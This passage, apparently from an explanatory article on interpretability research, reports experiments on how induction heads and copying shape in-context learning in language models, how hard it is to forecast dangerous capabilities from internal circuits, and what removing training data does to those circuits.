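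Şahin and colleagues also gave their models tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples with other countries. When they excluded examples that contained the right answer, the model that wasn't rewarded for copying began to succeed at about the same time as the ordinary model, and its final accuracy averaged 22.1 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for the ordinary model. So the sudden gain from longer contexts in ordinary training came mainly from copying, and broader learning from examples could begin without the phase change.

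Predicting a dangerous capability would be much harder. Aoyama and colleagues knew which circuit to look for and could measure it in dozens of finished runs before they fitted their formula. Barez and colleagues say nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is similarly retrospective. In one exception, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would acquire an ability.

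Induction also has few parts and is rewarded on almost a third of all tokens. The waiting time for a capability depends heavily on how many parts it has and how often it is rewarded in the training text, so a forecaster missing either number could be wrong by a large factor even if no luck is involved.

Developers who know what builds a circuit may also be able to interfere with it. When Chen and colleagues removed the most influential samples, this only delayed the induction heads, which eventually reached similar scores. Leaving every repeated pair out of the loss suppressed copying far more effectively, but it also raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.67 to 3.76 after 5,000 steps, because the model had lost an ability it could use on many tokens.
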